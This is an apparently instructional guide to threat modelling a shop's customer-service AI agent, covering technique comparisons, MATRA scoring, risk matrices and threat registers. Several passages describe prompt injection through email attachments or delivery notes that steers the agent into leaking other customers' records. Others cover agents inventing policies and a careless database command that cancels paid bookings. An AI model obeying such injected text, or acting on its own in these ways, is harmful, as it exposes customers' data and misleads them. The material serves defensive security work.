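There is little evidence on how well these methods work for systems with generative AI. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues produced some in July 2026. They narrowed 337 papers from a literature search to eight, and chose three techniques to apply to a real system at a small or medium-sized company.

The system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them. Like the shop's agent, it takes in text from outsiders and handles customer records. The researchers used a diagram with ten processes, seven data stores and 27 data flows, and concentrated on the parts that relied on a language model. They then compared each technique's results with the previous OWASP list for language-model applications. One of the list's ten entries did not apply to the system.

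| Technique | How it works | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-as-a-Service framework | STRIDE applied to groups of AI assets | Information disclosure, poisoning, unbounded consumption | Prompt injection and the five entries below |
| ADMIn | Lists of attacks on datasets, models and inputs | The same three and prompt injection | The five entries below |
| ThreatFinderAI | A tool that builds attack graphs from ATLAS and other sources | The same three and prompt injection | Supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, misinformation |

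Even the better techniques found only four of the nine applicable entries. The entries they missed would matter to the shop, because an agent that can pay refunds and email strangers is a case of excessive agency, and an invented policy is misinformation. A team that relied on any of these techniques could have listed T1 and missed the other three threats.

Seven members of the company's development team also rated the techniques. They preferred ThreatFinderAI on every measure, including effort. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". All three techniques scored lowest on finding threats that arise from how people and the system interact.

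The study covers only one system, and the researchers had to judge which findings matched which OWASP entry. They left a box blank when the match was unclear, which may understate what the techniques found. Their focus on the language-model steps may also have made supply chain problems harder to spot. The developers read a report on the results and did not apply the techniques themselves, so their ratings are first impressions. The study gives a team good reason not to assume that a method is complete because its name mentions AI, but it can't show which technique is best in general.

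### Harm without an attacker

Suppose the shop draws another attack tree, with "a customer relies on a promise the shop never made" at the top. If the team asks only how someone could cause this deliberately, it will find two main ways: a customer manipulates the agent into making the promise, or an intruder edits a help page. The shop could block both and still have T3.

The team can find this threat by asking how the same thing could happen without anyone trying to cause it. If the help pages don't cover returns of opened goods, for example, the agent may invent a rule. Two pages may give different deadlines. A customer may ask "I still have 60 days, don't I?" and the agent may agree. STRIDE doesn't lead the team to ask this question, since every identity is genuine and nobody has exceeded their rights. GovTech's scheme has a separate heading for agent failure, so the team has to consider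 it.

Asking the same question uncovers other accidents, such as over-reliance, which occurs when people trust an answer more than they should. Both customers and the shop's staff can do this. An employee who approves refunds above $50 may read only the agent's summary of the case, and the approval step then adds little protection. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues recommend tracing where a flawed output could go, who is responsible for checking it, and at what point too much trust becomes dangerous. They focus on software developers, but the exercise works just as well for refunds.

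People will also use the agent for things the shop never intended. The question about the damaged kettle is one example, and another customer may ask whether a supplement interacts with their medicine. GovTech lists unqualified medical, financial and legal advice as a risk of any agent that talks to people. The team should list the questions that fall just outside the agent's purpose, because customers will ask them in good faith.

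An ordinary mistake can hurt a vulnerable customer more. A child may be using a parent's account. Someone may mention suicide while asking about a debt, and a cheerful reply about payment dates would be a serious failure even if every date were correct. A customer with limited English may not notice that an answer contradicts itself. The team can go through its list of threats again with each of these people in mind and ask what would change.

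Runaway loops harm the shop directly. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which an agent keeps calling models or tools because nothing effectively stops it. One project it examines set no limit on web searches, so the program continued for as long as the model kept requesting them. An attacker can start such a loop, and so can a failed tool call that the agent keeps retrying. If the shop's refund tool pays the refund but loses the confirmation, the agent may pay it again.

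Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 such failures in 47 of them. That is under 1% of projects, but their scanner finds only loops visible in the code, so it can't detect an agent that keeps working without making progress. Popular agent frameworks offer limits on repetition, but developers sometimes leave them out or put them where they don't cover the loop. The shop should ask its provider what stops a retry, and whether the refund tool recognises a request it has already paid.

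Security catalogues contain little about these harms, mainly because their compilers set out to describe attacks. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) briefly describes the ten agentic entries, and only the description of cascading failures expressly allows for a simple fault. Human-agent trust exploitation covers people who trust an agent too much, but only where an attacker takes advantage of that trust. Over-reliance once had its own entry, LLM09, in OWASP's language-model list, but the 2026 list has no entry by that name.

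Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh in the 2026 list. OWASP notes that it is among the top threats by number of incidents, so practitioners still rank it lower than that count alone would suggest. They may be right to do so if most of those incidents did little damage. Security specialists also have less to do with such cases, since there is no intruder to keep out and often no flaw to patch.

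Lists organised by consequence work better here because a team can ask about each consequence without first imagining a culprit. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises one such list from Singapore's January 2026 governance framework for agents: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. When considering unfair actions, for example, the shop might check whether its agent grants refunds more readily to customers who write fluent English.

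The shop can also look for threats in its own customer complaints, which cover problems that catalogues miss. A customer who received a false promise will usually write to customer service rather than report it to a vulnerability database. The support staff who read those messages should be in the threat modelling meeting, because they know which policies customers already misunderstand and which questions the help pages don't answer.

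## Ranking the threats

The shop now has more threats than it can deal with before launch, so it has to decide which come first. It is safer to finish the list before scoring anything on it, but many teams start ranking too early. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Focus on high priority threats(?)* describes how this can lead teams to prioritise the threats they think of first, stop searching once they have found a few serious ones, and never return to the rest.

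Specialists often score a threat by multiplying its severity by its likelihood, but Microsoft argues that this is a mistake for AI systems used on a massive scale.

### Scoring a threat with MATRA

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) adapts a risk assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to AI agents. The method begins with the asset list and the data flow diagram, which the shop already has. Van hamme and Vissers also wrote the account of the Bunq test.

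The team first decides who or what could realistically cause harm. It keeps an attacker on the list only if they have a credible motive and a way to reach the system. The shop would keep dishonest customers and phishers but probably drop foreign intelligence services. It would also keep accidents, which need no motive.

Next, for each asset, the team asks the people who run the business how much damage the business would suffer if the asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only the right people can see the asset, integrity means that nobody has wrongly changed it, and availability means that people can use it when they need it. Damage is Low if losses are limited and recovery is quick, and Moderate if losses are noticeable and recovery takes effort. It is High if the business suffers major disruption, significant financial losses or serious harm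 to its reputation, and recovery is slow or impossible. The answers give the team specific bad outcomes, such as "a stranger obtains customers' order records".

The team then draws an attack tree for each outcome. The main branches are objectives, all of which an attacker must achieve. Under each objective are the routes to it that exist in this particular system. Two grades determine how likely each route is to work:

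- Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill the route demands. An unskilled attacker is a High fit for an easy route and a Low fit for a hard one.
- Residual success likelihood is the chance that the route works despite the existing controls. If there are no controls, it is High.

The team combines the two grades using a fixed table. For example, two Moderates make a Moderate, as does a High fit with a Low chance of success. A route that anyone could take therefore never falls to Low unless the company closes it completely. Accidents have no attacker whose skill the team could grade, so the team estimates how often the accident would happen on its own, and the final likelihood cannot exceed that estimate.

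The team takes the highest likelihood within each objective, because an attacker will choose the easiest route. It then takes the lowest of these across the objectives, because every objective must succeed. For example, data theft is unlikely if an outsider can easily steer the agent but has hardly any way to get data out. Finally, the team combines likelihood and impact, each scored from one to three, in a matrix.

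| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 (moderate risk) | 6 (high) | 9 (very high) |
| Moderate | 2 (low) | 4 (moderate) | 6 (high) |
| Low | 1 (very low) | 2 (low) | 3 (moderate) |

### A malicious customer

Van hamme and colleagues try the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent. They imagine a developer who runs a small online booking service alone and lets the agent answer support emails. The agent can run commands, query the live customer database and send messages on the developer's behalf. The developer gives it instructions through the messaging app Telegram.

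In one scenario, a customer with little technical skill emails support to try to get other customers' personal details. The customer has to steer the agent with text hidden in an email attachment and get the records out of the system. In the default setup, nothing effectively prevents either step, so the likelihood is High. The impact is also High because leaking personal data has legal consequences, and the score is 9.

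Putting the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access, leaves the score at 9, because the sandbox confines the commands the agent runs but the tool that sends email works outside it. Data can also leak through Telegram, which loads images automatically.

The score falls to 3 only if a list of permitted email recipients and a filter on links in the agent's replies are both added. Either control alone would leave the other route open, and the score would still be 9 because it uses the highest likelihood within an objective. With both controls, getting the data out becomes unlikely, and so does the theft.

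Steering the agent remains as likely as before. The agent's job is to read customers' emails, so the developer can't close that entry point.

Test results support keeping this rating High. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's reply gave no sign of it. Even at 0.5%, someone who can try 200 times should expect about one success.

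Unlike a real attacker, the competitors saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind. Newer models may also resist injection better. But a shop whose agent reads thousands of messages a day could not safely rate injection as unlikely based on these figures.

### A careless database command

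The other OpenClaw case involves no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a database command that leaves out the "unpaid" condition and cancels every old booking, including paid ones. Customers receive false cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to issue refunds.

Van hamme and colleagues score the threat of the agent changing the database by mistake at 6. Nothing stops the agent from making such a change, but they rate the chance of the mistake as Moderate. Giving the agent read-only access reduces the score to 3. The sandbox would make no difference, because the agent must reach the database to do its work.

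With read-only access, the agent can no longer cancel bookings, and the score doesn't reflect this loss. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest having a person confirm each change before it becomes final, which would keep the feature but take up the developer's time.

The score of 6 also depends on MATRA's rule that each outcome takes the highest rating from any cause. The team rated accidental damage to the database as Moderate and deliberate damage as High, so the outcome was rated High. With the Moderate rating, the score would have started at 4 and fallen to 2. Read-only access would look worthwhile under either rating, but the threat would rank lower under Moderate.

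### How far to trust the scores

All these scores come from expert judgement. Van hamme and colleagues did not attack a running system to see how often each route worked, so "falls to 3" describes a change in their assessment, not a measured fall in thefts. They use coarse grades to limit subjectivity and record a rating for every route so others can challenge it. Test results or operating logs could later replace some of these judgements.

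The matrix's coarse grades allow only six possible scores, so a control that prevents half of all successful attacks may not change the score.

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A tree contains only the routes that the analyst knows about or the catalogues list. Taking the highest and then the lowest likelihood can understate the risk when several moderately likely routes interact, so they advise teams to also consider the total number of open routes. They have tried the method on only one agent. That suits the shop, but a company with several cooperating agents may need to extend the method.

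MATRA also leaves out privacy-specific threat modelling, and that gap does affect the shop. MATRA can help the shop assess how well it protects its saved conversations, but the shop would have to decide separately whether to keep them for so long, or at all.

### Microsoft's objection to multiplying

Microsoft argues that multiplying impact by likelihood does not work for systems on a massive scale. A behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global deployment. Multiplying a high impact by a low likelihood gives a modest score, which may lead a team to dismiss a severe threat. In the MATRA matrix, for example, a rare disaster gets the same score, 3, as a constant nuisance. Microsoft calls this "false comfort" and treats the label "unlikely" on a severe threat as a reason to examine it more closely.

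*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of queries multiplied by the probability of failure. At a rate of one in 10,000 conversations, the shop's two invented policies a day add up to about 730 a year. A team that considered one conversation at a time would probably rate this threat as Low.

The shop is much smaller than the global services Microsoft has in mind, but a one-in-a-million failure would still happen there about seven times a year. The shop could tolerate seven invented return deadlines, but not seven home addresses given to the wrong people.

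A team may not know that a rare failure exists. If the shop ran 500 test conversations, it would have a 95% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers to each, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%.

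Those percentages don't apply to a support agent, since few customers ask for help with crimes. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, which is more relevant here. The failure rate the shop measures with its own test questions may therefore be far from the rate when customers ask the same questions in their own words.

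Researchers can partly overcome this problem. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the worst results from small tests to predict failures across up to a thousand times as many queries. Few shops have staff who could do this, so in practice most will have to guess how likely a rare failure is.

Microsoft's alternative uses the impact rating to set priority and the likelihood rating to choose the kind of response. A severe threat therefore gets attention however rare it is. People can handle rare and severe failures through escalation and review, but frequent failures need automated controls that can keep up with the volume.

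### Whether the two approaches conflict

A team using MATRA can address the part of Microsoft's objection that concerns the unit of measurement. The shop could define a High likelihood for accidents as "at least once a month across all conversations". The invented policy, which happens twice a day, would then correctly be rated High.

Changing the unit would not fix the arithmetic, because Low, Moderate and High are ranks, and High is not necessarily three times as bad as Low. Radiotherapy safety specialists have the same problem when they multiply three such ratings. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) acknowledges that different combinations of ratings can produce the same number, and that a larger number does not necessarily mean a higher risk, particularly when a harm is severe but rare.

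Ranking by impact alone can also leave many outcomes tied. In the OpenClaw study, eight of the nine bad outcomes had a High impact, so the developer could not have used impact to decide which of the eight to work on first.

Small harms can also add up. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) illustrates how a matrix can put risks in the wrong order by comparing a fuel leak of one ounce, five times an hour, with a leak of ten pounds once a week. The one-ounce leak loses more than 52 pounds a week, but ranking the leaks by the size of a single spill would put it second. A shop that looked only at the cost of a single $50 refund would make the same mistake.

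The two approaches have more in common than Microsoft's criticism suggests. MATRA starts with impact, and Van hamme and colleagues let teams use other kinds of scoring within it. Microsoft, in its shorter guidance, tells teams to assess both impact and likelihood when planning a response.

MATRA and Microsoft's approach conflict once a company has added controls. Under MATRA, a High-impact threat can fall from 9 to 3, the same score as a frequent nuisance. Under Microsoft's approach, it keeps its priority because the harm would be just as bad if the controls failed. A sensible compromise is to use impact to decide which threats stay under review, and changes in the MATRA score to compare controls. The shop would then keep reviewing High-impact threats even when their scores were low.

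### Comparing defences by cost

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) uses attack-defence trees, which are attack trees with the defences drawn next to the steps they obstruct. The same authors' earlier paper, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), multiplied likelihood by impact. The newer method replaces the likelihood grades with part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10 for software flaws. It scores each step on how easy it is to exploit, based on how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what access it needs, and whether a user has to act.

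They combine the scores as MATRA does, taking the highest score where any one step is enough and the lowest where all steps are necessary. They add impact only at the top of the tree. They then compare defences against prompt injection for a hospital assistant, grading costs from 1 to 4.

| Defences | CVSS score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | None |
| Protect one of the five ways to reach the prompt | 6.5 | 3 |
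| Protect all five | 5.3 | 2 to 3 |
| Only add light checks on the prompt's contents | 5.9 | 1 to 3 |
| Protect all five and require human approval for high-impact actions | 5.3 | 2 to 4 |

The comparison shows that protecting a single entry point achieves little when others are open. The light checks are worth the small effort they take, which helps a company that can't rebuild its login system before launch. Human approval doesn't change the score, because the difficulty of reaching the prompt already limits the attack. Nagaraja and Bahsi still recommend it as a last resort for dangerous actions, so a team that chose defences only to lower the score would miss a useful one.

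The CVSS scores are much less helpful for ranking. Before any defences, 13 of the 15 attack branches in the study scored exactly 7.5, although they involved different weaknesses. Nagaraja and Bahsi say that equal scores don't mean equal risks. The method also has no good way to score the shop's T3, because it considers how easy an attack is and T3 involves no attacker. The shop could use only the cost column for its own comparisons.

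### Ranking the shop's four threats

The shop rates the impact of each threat first.

T1, the leak of one customer's data to another, is High because the shop cannot take back a customer's address once it is disclosed. T4, the deceptive email, is also High because it could cost strangers far more than $50 each, and if mail providers began to block the shop's email address, its genuine messages would stop arriving.

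T2, the undeserved refund, is Moderate because the assumed loss of $10,000 a day is noticeable but not ruinous for a shop with this many customers, and the shop can stop the losses at once by switching off automatic refunds. T3, the invented policy, is Moderate because a customer who relies on a false deadline may be left with an expensive item they can't return, and the shop may have to pay for it.

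All four threats are likely in the design as it stands, because the shop has not yet closed any of the gaps it found.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) provides some evidence on T2 and T3 from simulated attacks on customer-service agents. For all the agents tested except those that used Claude, direct attacks succeeded most often in the financial fraud and misrepresented policy categories, while indirect attacks succeeded least often in those two. For these threats, the shop should therefore worry more about what customers type into the chat than about text hidden in a delivery note. These results don't show how often the agent invents a policy unprompted.

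The team then scores the threats again, assuming the main fixes are in place. The order tool would get the account number from the login system, and transcript emails would contain only a link that opens after login. The refund tool would check the courier's records, and the agent would answer policy questions only from the help pages.

| Threat | Impact | MATRA score now | MATRA score after the fixes | Place by impact |
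|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: data leak | High | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| T4: deceptive email | High | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| T3: invented policy | Moderate | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| T2: undeserved refund | Moderate | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Before the fixes, both methods rank T1 and T4 above T2 and T3, so the shop should start with the order tool and the transcript emails.

The team has to break the ties by judgement. It puts T1 above T4 because a leaked address can lead to physical harm. It puts T3 above T2 because a false promise hurts a customer who did nothing wrong, while the shop pays for refunds itself and has capped each one at $50. If the shop ranked by total money lost, T2 would come before T3, since it assumed 200 bad refunds a day and only two false promises.

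After the fixes, the MATRA order reverses. The fixes for T1 and T4 close the easy routes completely, and the team judges that the remaining routes, such as stealing a customer's login, are too hard for most of the likely attackers. T2 and T3 can't fall as far. Anyone can still lie to the agent, so even good refund checks leave the likelihood at Moderate. The agent will also still answer thousands of policy questions a day and get some wrong.

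The reversed order is useful for deciding where to spend money next, because another control on refunds would probably prevent more losses than another control on an order tool that already works. The reversed order would be a poor guide to which threats to watch, because T1's score of 3 depends on the check in the order tool. If a software update broke that check, T1's actual score would return to 9 while the table still showed 3.

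In April 2026, a small coding error at the Singapore food company Bee Cheng Hiang exposed the email addresses of more than 95,000 customers (Chee, 2026, *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed*). An employee had used an AI tool to write a program for sending marketing emails. Because a couple of brackets were in the wrong place, each message showed its recipients the addresses of everyone else in their batch of 1,000. The employee had tested the program, but checked the activity logs rather than the test email itself. The case involved no agent or attacker, and the regulator found no evidence of further misuse. The company might well have rated such a leak as unlikely beforehand.

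The shop can then use Microsoft's rule about likelihood to choose its responses. Once the fixes are in place, T1 and T4 should be rare but severe, so a named person should examine every suspected case. T2 and T3 will be too frequent for that, so the shop will need automated checks that can handle 20,000 conversations a day.

With so few grades, a single different rating could change the order. If the head of finance rated the refund losses as High, T2 would score 9 and share first place. Shostack + Friends Blog recommends studying whether different raters agree and whether the same person gives the same answer on another day. The shop can do a simple version by having two people rate the four threats separately and then discuss every grade they disagree on.

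## Writing the threat model down and getting it approved

The shop's team now has a map, a list of threats and a ranking, probably spread across a diagram, a spreadsheet and a few people's memories. Before launch, the team should combine them in one document and have someone with enough authority approve it. The document has to be short enough that people will open it again. A few pages and one table should do for an agent like the shop's.

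### What goes into the document

The document starts with its scope and version. The shop would name the agent, the versions of the model and the prompt, the three tools, and the two channels, chat and email. If the provider won't disclose the model version, the team should note this, because it has no sure way to tell when the model changes. The scope should also justify any task that goes beyond the six agencies' low-risk limit. The shop's agent reads home addresses, so the team should explain why the agent needs them and who agreed to this.

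The map comes next, including any parts still marked "unknown", followed by the assumptions, which are things the team relies on but has not proved. The shop assumes that only staff can edit its help pages, and that the provider will announce a new model before switching to it. The team should write down which threats depend on each assumption, so that someone knows which rows to reopen if it proves false. For example, if it turns out that customers can comment on the help pages, the planned fix for T3 is no longer sound.

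The team also lists the threats it ruled out, with a reason for each. The shop ruled out unexpected code execution because its agent doesn't write or run programs. A later reader can see from this reason that the decision no longer holds if someone gives the agent a programming tool.

The threat model then lists actions the agent must never take. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules. The shop already has a rule that the agent never gives a customer's address to anyone else. It might add that the agent never sends a refund to a card other than the one used to pay.

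IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how Dayos, which builds agents for business software, drew up its list from real work. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which includes security and permission changes. Sorting past requests probably produces a better list than asking people in a meeting to think of forbidden actions, and the shop has plenty of old support tickets to sort.

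### The columns of the threat register

The rest of the document is the threat register. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, offers a template for ordinary security risks. Its columns include the risk, its likelihood and impact, the response, the owner and the status. The template puts all the defences in a single description of the response. For an agent, it is better to give each kind of defence its own column, because a missing defence is easier to notice when it leaves a cell empty.

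| Column | What the team writes in it |
|---|---|
| Threat | The harm, in one sentence about a specific event |
| Cause | The missing check or other condition that lets it happen |
| Asset | What it damages, taken from the asset list |
| Rating | The impact and the MATRA score, kept separate |
| Permission limit | The restriction outside the model on what the agent can read, call or send |
| Output guardrail | The check on a reply or proposed action before it takes effect |
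| Test | What someone will try, and the result that counts as a pass |
| Monitoring signal | Something recorded in operation that would change if the threat came true |
| User notice | The words customers see about this risk, and where they see them |
| Residual risk | What can still go wrong with the defences in place, and who accepted it |
| Owner | One named person who answers for the row |
| Review date | When the owner must next check the row, even if nothing has happened |

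"None" will be the right entry in some cells. For example, the shop has little reason to show customers a notice about refund fraud. The team should still write "none" and give the reason, so that readers know the cell wasn't overlooked.

NIST suggests keeping the longer history of each risk in a separate record that includes the assumptions, the people who took part in the decision, and the dates of past and future assessments. This keeps the register readable.

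The shop can already fill in the threat half of its four rows. The ratings are those from before the fixes.

| Threat | Cause | Asset | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: Someone receives another customer's order record | The order tool can read every order and doesn't check whose order the agent requests | Order records; customers' physical safety | High impact, score 9 |
| T2: A customer gets a refund they are not owed | The refund tool relies on the customer's account of what happened to the parcel | The shop's money | Moderate impact, score 6 |
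| T3: The agent promises terms the shop doesn't offer | The help pages are silent or contradictory, and the agent fills the gap | The accuracy of the shop's promises | Moderate impact, score 6 |
| T4: A person who never contacted the shop gets a deceptive email from its address | The transcript tool sends text written by one person to any address that person types | The reputation of the shop's email address | High impact, score 9 |

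### An entry someone can check

Many registers contain an entry such as "Prompt injection, mitigated by guardrails". An assessor can't use it because it doesn't identify which text carries the attack, what the attacker gains or which guardrail is supposed to stop it. Bunq could truthfully have written this before Blue41's test, because the bank had guardrails.

NIST says a complete risk scenario covers the source of the uncertainty, any conditions that make the event possible, the resources affected and the expected result. In its example, construction work cuts a fibre-optic cable that had no protective conduit, the data centre loses its connection, and the company's financial systems become unavailable. Anyone who doubts this entry can check whether the cable has a conduit.

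The shop could replace its vague entry with the threat it has already written out, in which a hidden instruction in a delivery note gets the agent to reveal another customer's order. The permission limit would be "The order tool takes the account number from the login system and refuses any other." The test would be "Log in as one test customer and try to obtain another test customer's order." An assessor can check each of these statements against the running system.

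Specific entries take longer to write and go out of date sooner, but they make it possible to find out that a defence has gone. If the shop replaces its login system, the entry about the order tool may become false, while a vague entry such as "mitigated by guardrails" would be unaffected.

### Choosing a response to each threat

A deployer can remove the feature that creates a threat, reduce the risk, transfer it to someone else or accept it, and most threats need a combination of these responses. NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) has organisations add the chosen response to the register along with the risk's priority.

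For T4, the shop could drop transcripts with little loss, but that would leave the other routes in the attack tree open. It therefore keeps transcripts as a link that opens only after login, and has to deal with emails from false senders separately.

The shop can't remove T1 without removing most of the agent's usefulness, since customers mainly want to know where their orders are. It reduces the risk by making the order tool check whose order it is. Somebody could still steal a customer's password, and the shop accepts that remaining risk.

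For T2, the shop reduces the risk by checking the courier's records, then accepts some loss because the records can show that a parcel arrived, but not whether the vase inside was broken. The shop could demand photographs of every broken vase, but honest customers would have to take them too.

Transferring a risk usually means buying insurance or having a supplier agree to cover certain losses. This can shift the cost of T2 or T3, but it doesn't help the customer whose address has reached a violent former partner. IMDA also states that organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy.

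For T3, the shop could also take the risk back from the customer by honouring each false promise its agent makes, up to $100. At two false promises a day, this would cost at most $200 a day, far less than the refund fraud. It would also give dishonest customers a reason to coax promises out of the agent, so the shop would need to check the saved conversation before paying.

### Who may accept the remaining risk

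NIST separates risk appetite from risk tolerance, two decisions that companies often treat as one. Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk an organisation will take to achieve its aims, and its most senior leaders set it. Risk tolerance is narrower and, where possible, measurable. In NIST's example, the appetite requires email to work for most of the day, and the tolerance allows no interruption longer than five minutes during core hours.

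The shop's directors might state that they will accept some refund fraud in return for faster service. The tolerance could then be $2,000 a day in undeserved refunds, or 40 refunds at the full $50. The assumed loss before the fixes was $10,000 a day, so the refund checks would have to cut it by at least 80%. For T1, a daily allowance of leaked addresses would be indefensible. The tolerance could instead be a rule that after one confirmed leak, the shop switches off the order tool until it finds the cause.

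The person who accepts a risk should have the authority to stop the launch and should not be responsible for meeting the launch date. The choice of person also depends on who would be harmed. The head of finance can reasonably accept T2, because the loss falls on the shop's own budget. T1 and T4 would hurt customers and strangers who have no say in the decision, so the managing director should decide whether to accept them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want risk ownership for agents set out in policy. Having that policy saves the team from settling the question in the week before launch.

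IMDA suggests that senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may reach. Product teams would build, test and monitor the agent, and cybersecurity teams would set the baseline defences and carry out regular threat modelling. In a small shop, one person may hold several of these roles, but whoever built the refund tool still shouldn't be the only one to approve it.

An approval should name the version of the document, the residual risks accepted and the date the approval expires. An email that says only "Approved for launch" leaves out most of this, and after an incident people are likely to disagree about what it covered.

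### Dividing duties with suppliers

The shop also depends on companies it doesn't control. The model supplier trains the language model, and the platform is the service the agent runs on. IMDA notes that one organisation may fill several roles, so a provider that sells a finished agent may also run the platform. A workable division of responsibilities might look like this.

| Duty | Model supplier | Platform | Deployer |
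|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting injected instructions | Trains and tests the model | Keeps outside text apart from instructions where it can | Plans for the model to fail sometimes |
| Limiting tools | None | Supplies the controls | Chooses the settings |
| Keeping records | Announces model changes | Logs each tool call | Reads the logs and acts on alerts |
| Repairing flaws | Improves the model | Patches the software | Switches off the affected feature until the repair works |
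| Answering to customers | None | Helps to investigate | Replies, compensates and corrects |

The shop can't assume its suppliers have agreed to any of this. IMDA advises deployers to settle security, performance and data protection duties in the contract, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. They should also ask suppliers to disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data, and to provide technical features such as an identity for each agent and a log of tool calls. If a supplier can't provide these, the deployer can choose another supplier or give the agent less to do. A small shop has little power to change a large vendor's contract, so it will often have to give the agent less to do.

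The repair row matters because vendors can be slow to fix problems. The SalesBleed repairs took sixteen weeks. A deployer waiting for a repair needs its own way to turn off the affected feature, and the register should name the person who can do it.

### What Singapore asks of deployers

The shop can use Singapore's framework to check its document for gaps. Singapore launched the first version at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, addresses it to organisations that build their own agents as well as those that buy them. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and IMDA updated it again on 5 June. It covers four areas:

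- Assess and limit the risks before building. Deployers consider how much harm an agent could do and how likely it is to go wrong, then restrict its tools, data and freedom to act.
- Make people accountable. Deployers assign duties, decide which actions need a person's approval, and check that the approvals mean something.
- Put technical controls in place. This runs from design and pre-launch testing to a gradual rollout, monitoring and control of later changes.
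- Help users to act responsibly, mainly by informing the public and training staff.

The risk factors in the first area are the most useful part for a threat model. Five concern impact: how much error the setting can tolerate, access to sensitive data, access to external systems, the range of actions the agent can take, and whether anyone can reverse them. Five concern likelihood: the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task, exposure to external systems, reliance on an outside provider, and the complexity of the whole system. The shop's agent looks safe on complexity because it is a single agent with three tools, but riskier on data and reversibility because it reads home addresses and sends emails that nobody can recall.

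Singapore's IMDA is more permissive than the six agencies. It accepts that some risk will always remain and lets each organisation decide whether that risk is tolerable. This is more realistic for a shop whose agent must read orders to be useful, but a careless company can call almost anything tolerable because its framework sets no threshold. The agencies' low-risk limit is still a useful prompt for the written justification in the scope.

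One of the framework's case studies is Howard, an agent that answers outsiders' questions about Stability Solutions, a company that builds record-keeping systems on a blockchain. The company gives its 26 internal agents access to as much company information as possible, but it recognised that strangers could try to compromise Howard and added three kinds of control. Howard has its own memory, which contains only information that the internal agents select for it. Employees vet outsiders' messages before Howard receives them. The company also gave Howard explicit guardrails and a defined personality to make it less likely to disclose secrets.

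The separate memory is the control most worth copying, because Howard can't reveal information it never received. But the internal agents choose what goes into it, so a mistake by one of them could let a stranger get a trade secret from Howard. That selection step would need its own row in a threat register.

Vetting would not work for the shop. Spending 30 seconds on one message from each of 20,000 conversations would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Stability expects to stop vetting as Howard becomes safer and more reliable. A threat model should state what evidence would justify that step and who may approve it, but the case study gives neither. It also reports no test results, so it shows how one company reasoned about the added exposure but not how well the controls worked.

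### What reopens the document

NIST points out that a risk register describes risks at a single point in time, so the team should decide in advance which events will prompt it to revisit the threat model.

| Event | Example at the shop | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The agent can now change delivery addresses | The map, the never-list and the threat of parcel theft |
| New model | The provider switches to a newer version | Every test, because the same message may now get a different reply |
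| New channel | The shop adds a phone line | Proof of identity and the notices callers hear |
| New user group | Business customers share one account | Who may see whose orders, and the refund cap |
| Incident | A customer reports seeing a stranger's order | That row and any other row that relies on the same check |

IMDA adds changes in the law, changes in the business and declining performance as reasons for a review. It suggests a light review for minor edits to the prompt, a full review for a new model or more autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions. A light review could be a mistake for the shop because its refund rules are in the prompt, so an edit to one sentence could create T3 for every customer who asks about returns. The shop can use the light review for edits to tone, but it needs to rerun the tests when it edits the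 rules.

A new tool can do harm even when it looks minor. In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, an organisation adds an outside scheduling component to its customer support agent without properly reviewing the component's access. An attacker takes over the component and uses it to reach account functions, then billing and refunds. The attack works partly because the system relies on earlier permission decisions instead of checking each request.

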